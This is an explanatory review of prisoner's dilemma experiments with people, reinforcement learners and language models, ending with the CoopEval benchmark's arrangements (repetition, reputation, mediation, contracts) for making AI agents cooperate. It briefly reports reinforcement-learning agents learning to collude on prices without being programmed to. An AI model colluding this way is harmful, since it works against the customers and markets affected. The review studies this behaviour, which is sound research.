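Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 113 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They played 20 series a day on 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. Each series was exactly ten rounds with a randomly chosen partner, and the payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1. The 94 people who completed the experiment played an average of 375 series each.

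In the first week, much as in the New York experiment, players settled on threshold strategies and first defections moved earlier. But from about the seventh day, the distribution of first defections stopped changing significantly from day to day. Players cooperated in more than 84 percent of moves over the whole month.

The researchers attribute this to 36 players, almost 40 percent of the total, who nearly always cooperated as long as their partner did, including in the last round. From the second day onwards, these "resilient cooperators" earned less than everyone else. In a survey afterwards, 33 of the 36 described their strategy the same way. Some said they cared about the other player or about fairness, while others thought cooperation was in their own long-term interest.

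Such a minority can stop the erosion by making it more profitable for the others to defect later. Suppose that 40 percent of players are resilient and all the others defect from round 7. One of these others could gain an average of 0.4 points per series by defecting from round 6 instead, but 1.2 points by waiting until round 10. A player who waited would lose 2 points against another early defector but gain 6 against a resilient cooperator. Defection should therefore stop moving to earlier rounds before it reaches round 7. In the experiment, the other players first defected in round 8 on average.

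The same reasoning gives the smallest resilient minority that can have this effect. If everyone else defects from round 1, a player who waits until round 10 to defect gains 18 points against a resilient cooperator and loses 2 against a defector. Waiting gives a higher expected score if more than one partner in ten is resilient. Mao and colleagues found a tipping point at about the same share in their simulations. Cooperation lasted for at least 4,000 series when 40 percent of players were resilient, but unravelled to the first round when none were. For ten rounds of game A the required share would be about 5 percent, and for game B about one partner in 66,000.

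These results strongly support the case for cooperating in a series with a known end, especially the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. The selfish majority cooperated for most of each series because enough partners would cooperate in return. The resilient minority don't fit that model's account of a selfish player, since they gave up money in the last round day after day. If they did so out of concern for others, their points didn't measure everything they cared about.

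Two features of the experiment probably helped cooperation. The players formed two separate groups of fewer than 60 people, so over the month each pair met about seven or eight times. They couldn't recognise each other, but they could have worked out that they would meet again, and might have hoped to keep the whole group cooperative. The gain from betrayal was also at the low end of the range experimenters use. Cooperation might settle at a lower level among strangers who meet only once, or when the gain from betrayal is larger.

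### How well the thresholds predict cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested the grim-trigger threshold for δ and the stricter threshold of 1 − K on data from 2,415 people. The data covered 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, including single-round games. The researchers looked at the first round of the seventh series, when people had some experience.

When δ was below the grim-trigger threshold, 14 percent cooperated, compared with 49 percent when it was above. For the stricter threshold, the figures were 16 and 56 percent. Cooperation was therefore more common above each threshold, but far from guaranteed. This counts against the assumption, made by some economists, that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

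Much of the remaining variation depends on what a player loses by being betrayed. The next table shows four sets of payoffs from the survey, all with δ = 0.75 and g = 1. The grim-trigger threshold does not depend on ℓ, so it was 0.5 in all four.

| Loss from being betrayed (ℓ) | Confidence needed (p*) | People | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11% | 56 | 59% |
| 0.5 (the same game as game A) | 20% | 114 | 54% |
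| 1 | 33% | 42 | 40% |
| 8 | 80% | 20 | 0% |

Some of these groups are small, and the experiments differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that people worry about being exploited. It also shows how cautious they are, since almost half of the players in game A defected even though a player needs only 20 percent confidence in the partner for cooperation to be the better plan.

The gain from betrayal affects cooperation even when the K-index is the same. Dal Bó's experiment used two sets of payoffs, 100, 65, 35 and 10 in one and 100, 75, 45 and 10 in the other. Both have a K-index of one third, but the gain from betraying a cooperator is 35 points in the first and 25 in the second. Their grim-trigger thresholds are therefore about 0.54 and 0.45. When δ was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the larger gain and 19 percent with the smaller one. The ten-point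 difference had a large effect because this δ lies between the two thresholds, so mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium only with the smaller gain.

These patterns take time to appear. Early experiments, in which each person played only one series for each value of δ, found that a longer expected future made little difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that, in a game where g and ℓ are both 0.5, raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in the first series and from 20 to 81 percent in the fifteenth. People seem to learn when cooperation is worthwhile by playing, rather than by working it out in advance.

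The thresholds only partly explain when people cooperate. In a more recent paper, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko still consider it unclear what exactly determines cooperation, since some people cooperate in single-round games and others defect when many rounds are expected.

### Risk, temptation and the gain from cooperation

Single-round games best show how people respond to the payoffs themselves, because nobody can retaliate. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies, covering more than 3,500 participants. She compared two measures of the incentive to defect, controlling for what the players gain by cooperating.

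| Index | Formula | Meaning | Game A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | (P − S)/P | share of P lost by cooperating with a defector | 100% |
| Temptation | (T − R)/T | share of T given up by cooperating with a cooperator | 40% |
| Efficiency | (R − P)/R | share of R lost if both defect | 67% |

Mengel found that risk best explained the differences in cooperation between single-round games, while temptation best explained the differences between series with a known end. A plausible reason is that a player who cooperates conditionally in a series loses P − S at most once, so the loss matters less as the series gets longer, but the temptation to defect first returns in every round. In a single-round game, no later rounds can make up for the loss. She concluded that policymakers who want more cooperation would do better to reduce the risk of cooperating than the temptation to defect.

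Gächter and colleagues came to a different conclusion about single-round games. They first reanalysed the 73 in Mengel's data. Across all 73, a 10-point rise in the risk index went with about 2.6 percentage points less cooperation, and a 10-point rise in efficiency with about 2.9 points more. But only 36 met both standard conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. In those games, the estimated effect of risk fell by more than four fifths and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of efficiency hardly changed.

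The second condition may matter because, in games that fail it, a betrayal can raise the pair's total payoff. A higher S in those games lowers the risk but also makes being betrayed look like a contribution to a good joint result. Gächter and colleagues suggest this may be why risk seemed so important in the full data. However, the reanalysis included only 36 games, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

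They then ran experiments in which they chose the payoffs themselves. In a preliminary experiment, 62 people played 15 different games, and efficiency was the only index with a clear effect. For the main experiments, they designed eight games covering every combination of low and high values of the indices. In the first main experiment, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 Mechanical Turk workers were to play all eight games without learning the results until the end. In the second, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers each played just one. The table shows how average cooperation changed between the low and high values of each index.

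| Change in the index | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, from 55% to 90% | −2 points | −3 points | −1 point |
| Temptation, from 17% to 38% | −9 points | −11 points | no change |
| Efficiency, from 20% to 60% | +10 points | +5 points | +8 points |

Risk made no significant difference in any group. Temptation strongly affected people who saw several games but had no effect on those who saw only one. Only efficiency raised cooperation in all three groups, and Gächter and colleagues call this their most robust finding. The 2021 version of their paper emphasised the effect of temptation instead.

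Differences in design can explain most of the disagreement. Mengel compared games from many laboratories, which also differed in their instructions and participants and had chosen payoffs for unrelated purposes. Gächter and colleagues used only games that met both conditions, and they changed one index at a time while keeping everything else the same. Their results on temptation show that the number of games each person sees also matters. Someone who plays eight games can notice that betrayal earns 300 points in one and 100 in another, while someone who plays only one has nothing to compare it with and may not think of 300 points as a large temptation.

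In these experiments, higher efficiency also meant less severe betrayal. To raise the efficiency index while holding the other two indices steady, the researchers halved both P and S. In one pair of games, this tripled the value of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P, from 100 to 300 points, but it also halved the loss from being the only cooperator, from 220 to 110. The gain from betrayal stayed at 100. Relative to R − P, the gain fell from 1 to 0.33 and the loss from 2.2 to 0.37.

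So severity affects cooperation even in a single round, where the dominance argument implies it shouldn't, but the effect is fairly modest. Across the groups and games in the main experiments, cooperation was about 3 percentage points higher for each 0.1 rise in the K-index. Those games had K-indices from 0.13 to 0.59, so they are weak evidence about game B, where K is almost 1. The mildest single-round game in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey had a K-index of about 0.69, and 42 percent of its 36 players still cooperated in their seventh game. In the survey's other single-round games, between 5 and 27 percent did.

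Gächter and colleagues also asked people how likely they thought the other player was to cooperate. Those who expected cooperation were much more likely to cooperate themselves. In the one-game experiment, people certain that their partner would cooperate were about 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than people certain that their partner would defect. A player who followed the dominance argument would defect in both cases. Hofstadter's argument would predict this pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence about a similar partner's. But the pattern would also appear if people like to return kindness, or if they decide first and then assume that others are like them, and we can't distinguish between these explanations using the answers people gave.

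### Large sums of money

Most of these experiments paid roughly $8 to $20 an hour, and people might behave differently when much more is at stake. Gächter and colleagues cite two studies of related games, about contributing to a shared fund and trusting a stranger, in which higher stakes made little difference. In 2012 the economists Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler published a study of far larger sums on the British game show *Golden Balls*, which ended with two contestants deciding whether to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that person got everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. The jackpots averaged more than $20,000, and 53 percent of contestants chose to split.

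The game differs slightly from a prisoner's dilemma because a contestant whose partner steals gets nothing either way. There is therefore temptation but no risk in Mengel's sense, which may have made splitting easier. The contestants also talked face to face before choosing, in front of an audience. The show is still a good test of scale, because a larger jackpot only multiplies every payoff, which in theory should make no difference.

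Contestants were most willing to split the smallest jackpots. Cooperation fell as the sums grew, then levelled off. Van den Assem and colleagues noticed that even the smaller jackpots were often worth hundreds of pounds, which most people would take seriously in daily life. They called contestants' willingness to split these sums the "big peanuts" effect. The sums looked trivial beside the jackpots that contestants had hoped for earlier in the show, so contestants treated them as too small to be worth a betrayal.

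## What learning algorithms and language models do

Researchers have tested two kinds of software in the prisoner's dilemma. Reinforcement learners start without a plan and repeat whatever has earned high rewards. Language models have already been trained on plenty of writing about the game. Theory makes fairly precise predictions about the learners, but its implications for language models are much less clear.

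### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p and shifts p towards whichever move earns more. Its partner cooperates with probability q, whatever the learner does. A small increase in p changes the learner's expected payoff at the rate

−[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)]

The bracket is a weighted average of greed and fear, so the rate is negative for every q. The learner cooperates less and less, and two such learners end up defecting against each other. Neither learner's rule includes what both would gain by changing together.

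Severity affects how long a learner takes to detect the advantage of defecting. If the partner moves at random, a learner that records only its own payoffs needs about 11 tries of each move in game A before that advantage is twice the sampling error. In game B it needs more than 100 million, because the partner's choice changes the sentence by 7,304 days and defecting saves only one day. A learner that also records the partner's moves needs only a few tries, because it can compare its own two moves against the same move by the partner.

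In a repeated game, learners can reach cooperation if their moves can depend on earlier rounds. The programmer sets δ directly, as the learner's discount factor. When two learners each choose between grim trigger and constant defection, and gradually favour the plan that earns more, the outcome depends on whether they start by choosing grim trigger with a probability above p*. The same threshold applies in the populations that Dal Bó and Fréchette discussed. In game A with δ at 0.75, a pair that starts by choosing grim trigger more than 20 percent of the time reaches full cooperation, while a pair that starts lower ends up defecting. Learners that start by choosing each plan half the time need a δ above 1 − K to reach cooperation.

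Learners that have grim trigger as an option from the start have an advantage over those that start with random single moves, which must first discover reciprocity. As long as a learner's partner also moves at random, nothing the learner does affects the partner's later moves, so defecting gives it a higher payoff. Both may settle on defection before either has learned to retaliate. But some learners get past this stage. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that reinforcement learners setting prices could learn to collude without being programmed to.

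Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the game unchanged, but it can change what a population of learners does. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models 100 players who sometimes copy another player's strategy, with a probability that rises with that player's earnings. They play series of ten rounds, with occasional mistakes, using one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, or win-stay, lose-shift. Larger payoffs make the players respond more strongly to the same relative difference in success. With payoffs at a hundredth of their normal size, the population spent 27 percent of its time at constant defection, barely more than the 25 percent expected by chance. This rose to 61 percent at normal size and 97 percent at ten times normal size.

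### Whether language models defect in a known last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt described the payoffs in words, listed all earlier moves, and gave the current round and the total number of rounds. Random letters such as J and F stood for the two moves, so a model couldn't pick the nicer-sounding word.

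The average cooperation rate across the ten games that measured it ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Only four of those games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, so the averages also reflect other games, such as contributing to a shared fund and deciding whether to visit a bar that might be too crowded. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in series of ten rounds, and how they responded to their partner's previous move.

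| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% | 72% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | under 1% | 2% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6's 57 percent cooperation rate in the last round may reflect its opponents' behavior rather than indecision. The larger models in the table met only scripted opponents, some of which defected often or always. Opus 4.6 would cooperate 57 percent of the time in round 10 if about six in ten opponents had cooperated in round 9 and it responded to them as it did in the rest of the series. The change between the last two rounds is more informative than the level. Opus 4.6 barely changed, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 54 percent to zero.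 Each of these models played only one match per opponent in each game, but Gemini 3 Pro's zero still covers about 60 matches.

Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates tit for tat until near the end. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro was responding well to its actual opponents, many of which were scripts like tit for tat. In ten rounds of game A against tit for tat, a player gets 30 points by always cooperating, 32 by defecting only in the last round, and 14 by defecting throughout. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the best reply to such an opponent, and it follows only the first step of backward induction, which is to defect in the last round.

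GPT-5 Nano defects in almost every round, which matches full backward induction. But a model that treated each round as a separate game, and defected because defection is dominant, would make the same moves. Either way, it gives up 18 points against tit for tat by playing the equilibrium strategy.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, looked at the last round more closely, in an October study of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. All three can reason at length before answering. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 2, which is game A with two points added to each. The models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. One script was generous, always returning cooperation and sometimes forgiving defection. The other, an "extortion" strategy, cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worth the model's while, and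 exploited it the rest of the time. The researchers also told the model whether its partner had a cooperative or competitive reputation, or none, and showed it a picture of the partner's face after each round.

The models nearly always defected in the last round against the extortion script. Against the generous script, Claude always cooperated in round 20 and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more often when the partner's expressions suggested goodwill, such as regret after exploiting the model. Last-round behaviour seems to depend on the setting as well as the model, since a model from the same family that never cooperated in Affonso's last round did so reliably here, with the same relative payoffs.

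Claude's last-round cooperation could come from a lasting preference for cooperating or from a failure to treat the last round as different. de Melo and colleagues checked for one kind of confusion by also giving the models a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The three newer models cooperated every time, so they could evidently tell which move had the higher payoff, at least in an easy case. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60 percent of the time. Their cooperation in the dilemma is harder to interpret, since they often missed the higher payoff even when cooperating would have earned it.

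Smaller models may fail to take advantage of the last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested models from the Qwen 2.5 family on a public goods game, which is similar to the prisoner's dilemma but has more than two players. Each of four players had 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. A player who contributed a token therefore lost 0.6 tokens overall, while the other three gained a total of 1.2.

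The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, as theory predicts. But they didn't contribute less in the last round of a fixed-length game, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last. Teo concludes that they had learned to associate finite games with less cooperation, without reasoning backward from the last round. Affonso accepts that the larger Claude models may also not use this backward induction. Cooperation in the last round is therefore weak evidence that a model would still cooperate after fully considering what it could gain by defecting.

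### When the end is uncertain

If a model cooperates because the match may continue, it should cooperate less when the match is likely to end sooner. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using the payoffs of game A. They told the models to maximise their total score and told them the probability that each round would be the last. The models played in tournaments of 24 players alongside ten classic strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger. After each of the first four phases, successful players became more numerous and unsuccessful ones died out.

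| Chance of ending | Continuation probability δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o Mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits both of game A's thresholds for δ, which are 0.5 for cooperation to be an equilibrium and 0.6 for it to be the safer choice. GPT-4o Mini seems to have moved in the wrong direction by cooperating more in shorter matches, but part of that rise comes from match length itself. With a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, when the partner hasn't yet done anything to punish. A player that starts by cooperating and retaliates later will therefore cooperate more often in short matches without changing strategy.

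This way of playing still fared badly. GPT-4o Mini had died out by the third phase, and by the fifth, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini. Gemini's 2 percent also reflects its opponents, which were increasingly copies of itself that defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact percentages could easily differ in a repeat.

In their written explanations, the models often mentioned the chance of another round, but they could draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one match with a 25 percent chance of ending after each round (δ = 0.75), Gemini defected, writing that it should "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term" and noting that its opponent had already defected twice. The opponent was playing generous tit for tat, which defects only in reply to a defection, so Gemini had provoked both defections. Cooperating with this opponent would have earned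 Gemini more points.

### How a hidden horizon can spoil the test

In the first version of a benchmark for language models, Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun compared cooperation over 15 rounds of game A with the theoretical prediction of constant defection. They later checked the transcripts and published a correction, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026). The prompts had given the current round but not the total, so the series had no known end and cooperating through the last round did not contradict the theory.

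The audit found a second problem, which explained much of an apparent decline in cooperation toward the end of the game. The researchers had limited the length of each answer, and some models reached the limit during hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded each empty answer as a defection, including 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2. In the original records, cooperation seemed to fall to 76 percent. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun counted only real answers, it stayed between 89 and 95 percent throughout.

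### When only the units change

Han and colleagues tested whether language models respond to the size of the numbers when the game stays the same. They used penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, so T is 0, R is −2, P is −6 and S is −10. This is equivalent to the game with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, because doubling those payoffs and subtracting 10 gives the same numbers. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten constants between 0.01 and 1,000, so the worst penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000 while the ratios between the payoff differences stayed the same.

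Each of five models played ten-round games against a copy of itself. The prompts described a criminal interrogation in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. They gave the number of rounds, instructed each player to minimise its own total penalty, and included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". With ten repeats of every combination, this came to 10,000 games and 200,000 moves. The table shows average cooperation at six of the ten scales, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all ten.

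| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 44% | 41% | 40% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 66% | 65% | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 75% | 73% | 68% | 19 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 41% | 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 88% | 65% | 87% | 64 points |

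Every model's cooperation varied with scale by more than chance could plausibly explain. When the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the pairs, gaps this large appeared in at most about 1 in 400 reshuffles. Grok's cooperation rate in English was 14 percent at the smallest scale and 100 percent at the largest. People in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data showed no significant response to scale, but they played for real money and the models did not.

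Some models became more cooperative as the numbers grew and others less. These changes mostly cancelled out when the models were averaged, so the combined cooperation rate varied by only 15 points. The overall trend across scales came mainly from Grok and was not statistically significant without it.

Grok's cooperation rose to 91 percent when the penalties doubled, fell to 65 percent at 100 times their normal size and then rose again. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that the models cared steadily more, or less, as the stakes rose. A model might instead give a fixed weight to things outside the payoff table, such as behaving nicely, so that larger penalties count for more in comparison. But a fixed preference for cooperation should then lead to less cooperation as the penalties grow, and GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok moved the other way.

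The effect appears in the first round, when the model has received only its instructions and the payoffs. Grok's opening cooperation varied by 76 points across the scales, so the differences can't have come only from how matches developed. Most of the change happened at or below the normal scale. Han and colleagues suggest this may be because payoffs below 1 are rare in training text and the models process them differently. Other possible explanations they consider are the later stages of training, distorted versions of human reactions to stakes, and the fixed parts of the prompt. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

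When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, this reversed for Claude and Gemini and roughly disappeared for GPT, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. Qwen cooperated in 44 percent of moves on average, but in 7 percent when called cooperative and 80 percent when called selfish. The players in the story are suspects under interrogation, and Han and colleagues think Qwen and Grok may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police rather than with the accomplice.

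Differences between languages are less reliable because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the models to maximise their reward. The researchers kept this mistake from an earlier study so that the results would be comparable. It doesn't affect comparisons between scales in the same language.

Han and colleagues' results suggest that a language model might play game B differently if the prompt gave the prison sentences in years instead of days. The gain from testifying would then be about 0.003 years.

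### When the payoff ratios change

Testing how models respond to severity requires changing the ratios between payoffs, not just their units. Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma change these ratios. The table shows the rescaled gain from betrayal (g) and loss from being betrayed (ℓ) for each version.

| Affonso's label | T, R, P, S | g | ℓ | K-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
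| Medium | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Harsh | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Mild | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

The "mild" version has the lowest temptation payoff but also the lowest K-index, so by that measure it favours cooperation least. Raising P from 1 to 2 halved the benefit of mutual cooperation and doubled the loss from being the only cooperator. The medium and harsh versions also fail the condition 2R > T + S. Affonso's published tables combine all four versions with the other cooperation games, so they don't show how any model responded to the differences between versions. The public data would allow this comparison.

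The same experiment included public goods games in which each token returned 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 to each of four players. At 0.8, withholding a token gains a player 0.2 and reduces the others' combined return by 2.4. The harm is twelve times the gain, far below the 7,304 times in game B, but the temptation is much milder than in game A. Affonso's tables also include these results only in the combined averages.

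Affonso's canonical version, Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Pechon-Elkins and Chun's series, and de Melo and colleagues' experiment all have the payoff ratios of game A, so differences between their results must come mostly from something other than severity. For the same reason, these experiments provide very little evidence about how language models would treat a betrayal that gains almost nothing.

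### Why cooperation is high in some studies and absent in others

In CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark, recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, while Pechon-Elkins and Chun found cooperation rates of around 90 percent in a repeated game. The number of rounds can account for much of this difference. A player that defects only in the last round cooperates 95 percent of the time in a 20-round game but never in a single-round game. GPT-5.2 behaved much like this in de Melo and colleagues' experiment, where it mostly cooperated with generous partners until round 20 and then always defected. When matches became very short, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 85 to 2 percent.

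A model's cooperation rate also depends on its partner. The three newer models in de Melo and colleagues' study cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with the generous script and 18 percent with the extortion script. In Affonso's experiment, the smaller models played against each other as well as against scripts, so a model's average partly reflects how many defectors it met. Evidence that models reciprocate can also be misleading. Han and colleagues found that each of their five models' moves depended more on the model's own previous move than on its partner's. A model that tends to repeat its moves will seem to reciprocate against a tit-for-tat partner, because the partner's last move copied the model's move from the round before.

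A language model instructed to maximise its own score can still cooperate in a long repeated game. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave GPT-4o Mini this instruction, and it cooperated in 88 percent of its moves when the game had a 10 percent chance of ending each round. It cooperated in only 50 percent of moves in Affonso's games, where the published example prompt states the rules but no goal. In a single-round game, the instruction removes one of the few reasons to cooperate, which is concern for the partner's payoff.

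OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Mini cooperated in 6 percent of moves in Affonso's games, but it must have cooperated more often in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prisoner's dilemma. It made almost a fifth of the valid moves there, so if it had cooperated as rarely, the overall cooperation rate could not have exceeded about 83 percent. The actual rate was at least 89 percent. Players in that experiment could exchange promises and didn't know when the series would end, and either difference might explain the change.

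Results for one model also do not reliably predict how its successors will behave. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent for version 2.0 to 57 percent for version 3. The larger GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 cooperated at rates of 23 and 48 percent. If a company replaced one model with the next, its software could therefore switch from reciprocating to defecting almost constantly, or the reverse, even if the payoffs and instructions stayed the same.

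## Arrangements that make AI agents cooperate

Because a model's habit of cooperating may not carry over to its successor, a company could instead change the rules of the game so that even a selfish agent does best by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts.

Their version of the prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 2, so greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 1. The K-index is 1/3, a little lower than in game A.

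### Repetition and reputation

Under repetition, the same two agents play another round with probability δ. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 0.5, and Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8. Their agents could see only the last three rounds, but three rounds of punishment are enough to deter defection, because a defector loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points.

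In the reputation arrangement, each agent meets a new partner every round and sees part of that partner's record. If everybody refuses to cooperate with known defectors, a defector loses as much as it would with a fixed partner. But a justified punishment looks the same as a betrayal in a list of moves. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of record. One showed the partner's recent games, and the other also showed the earlier games of the agents the partner had met.

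Both arrangements work only if the game has no known last round, and the larger the temptation to defect, the more future payoffs have to count. If the temptation payoff T were 11 instead of 3, the weight on future payoffs, δ, would have to be at least 0.9.

### Mediation and contracts

A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, following a rule that both agents know beforehand. A good rule for this game is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. The table shows what an agent gets under this rule.

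| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. An agent that defects against a delegating partner gets P instead of R, so the size of T doesn't matter. In this respect mediation resembles program equilibrium, but the agents have to trust the mediator instead of reading each other's code. The mediator must defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone, because if it cooperated, delegating would be no safer than cooperating.

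A contract attaches payments to the agents' moves and takes effect only if both agents sign it. Under one such contract, a defector pays the other agent a fine. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 3 minus the fine, so a fine of 1 is enough to make cooperation a best reply. With a fine of 2, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does.

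Cooperation becomes dominant once the fine exceeds both greed and fear. The fine must be more than 2 points in game A and more than one day in game B, if prisoners could transfer days in jail. The harm to the victim doesn't affect this minimum, but a fine that fully compensates the victim, R − S, is always large enough in games where 2R > T + S. Fines must be higher if some defections go unnoticed. If only one in ten is noticed, the fine in CoopEval's game has to exceed 10 points, more than three times the highest payoff.

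| Arrangement | Works in a single round | Effect of a larger temptation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | no | δ must be higher | a recognisable partner and a good chance of meeting again |
| Reputation | no | δ must be higher | reliable records attached to lasting identities |
| Mediation | yes | none | a third party that both agents trust |
| Contracts | yes | the fine must be higher | enforcement, and something of value that can change hands |

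### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a game has an outcome every player prefers to one of its equilibria, each of the four arrangements makes that outcome's payoffs possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation require a high enough δ, and reputation also requires the fuller kind of record. If agents see only recent rounds, as in the experiments, the proof gives only a Nash equilibrium.

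The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate, sign or cooperate. Only experiments can show which equilibrium real agents reach.

### How six language models responded

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on and off. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games with a similar conflict:

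- a public goods game with three players
- a trust game, in which one player invests money with another, who can share the returns or keep them
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number and the lower number earns a bonus at the other player's expense

Every combination of models played each game three times, except under reputation, where partners changed from round to round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The prompts gave the moves neutral labels and told each model to maximise its own points. Under mediation and contracts, each player proposed a design, and the players then voted on which to use.

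Without any arrangement, five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about 20 percent of the time in the public goods game and about half the time in the other games.

The first column of figures in the next table gives the share of cooperative moves in the prisoner's dilemma. This share can be calculated from the average score because each cooperative move adds 1 point to the pair's total. The other columns cover all four games and give the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0 percent means universal defection and 100 percent means full cooperation.

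| Arrangement | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Gain achieved, all four games | Gain achieved after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 41% | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 23% | not measured |
| Mediation | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediation did best overall, but they did only slightly better than repetition in the prisoner's dilemma. Much of the contracts' advantage came from the public goods game, where players achieved 88 percent of the possible gain with contracts, 47 percent with mediation and 33 percent with repetition. One likely reason is that a player in a group of three can't withhold a contribution from a defector without also hurting the third player. Repetition did best in the trust game.

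The models were fairly good at designing their own rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

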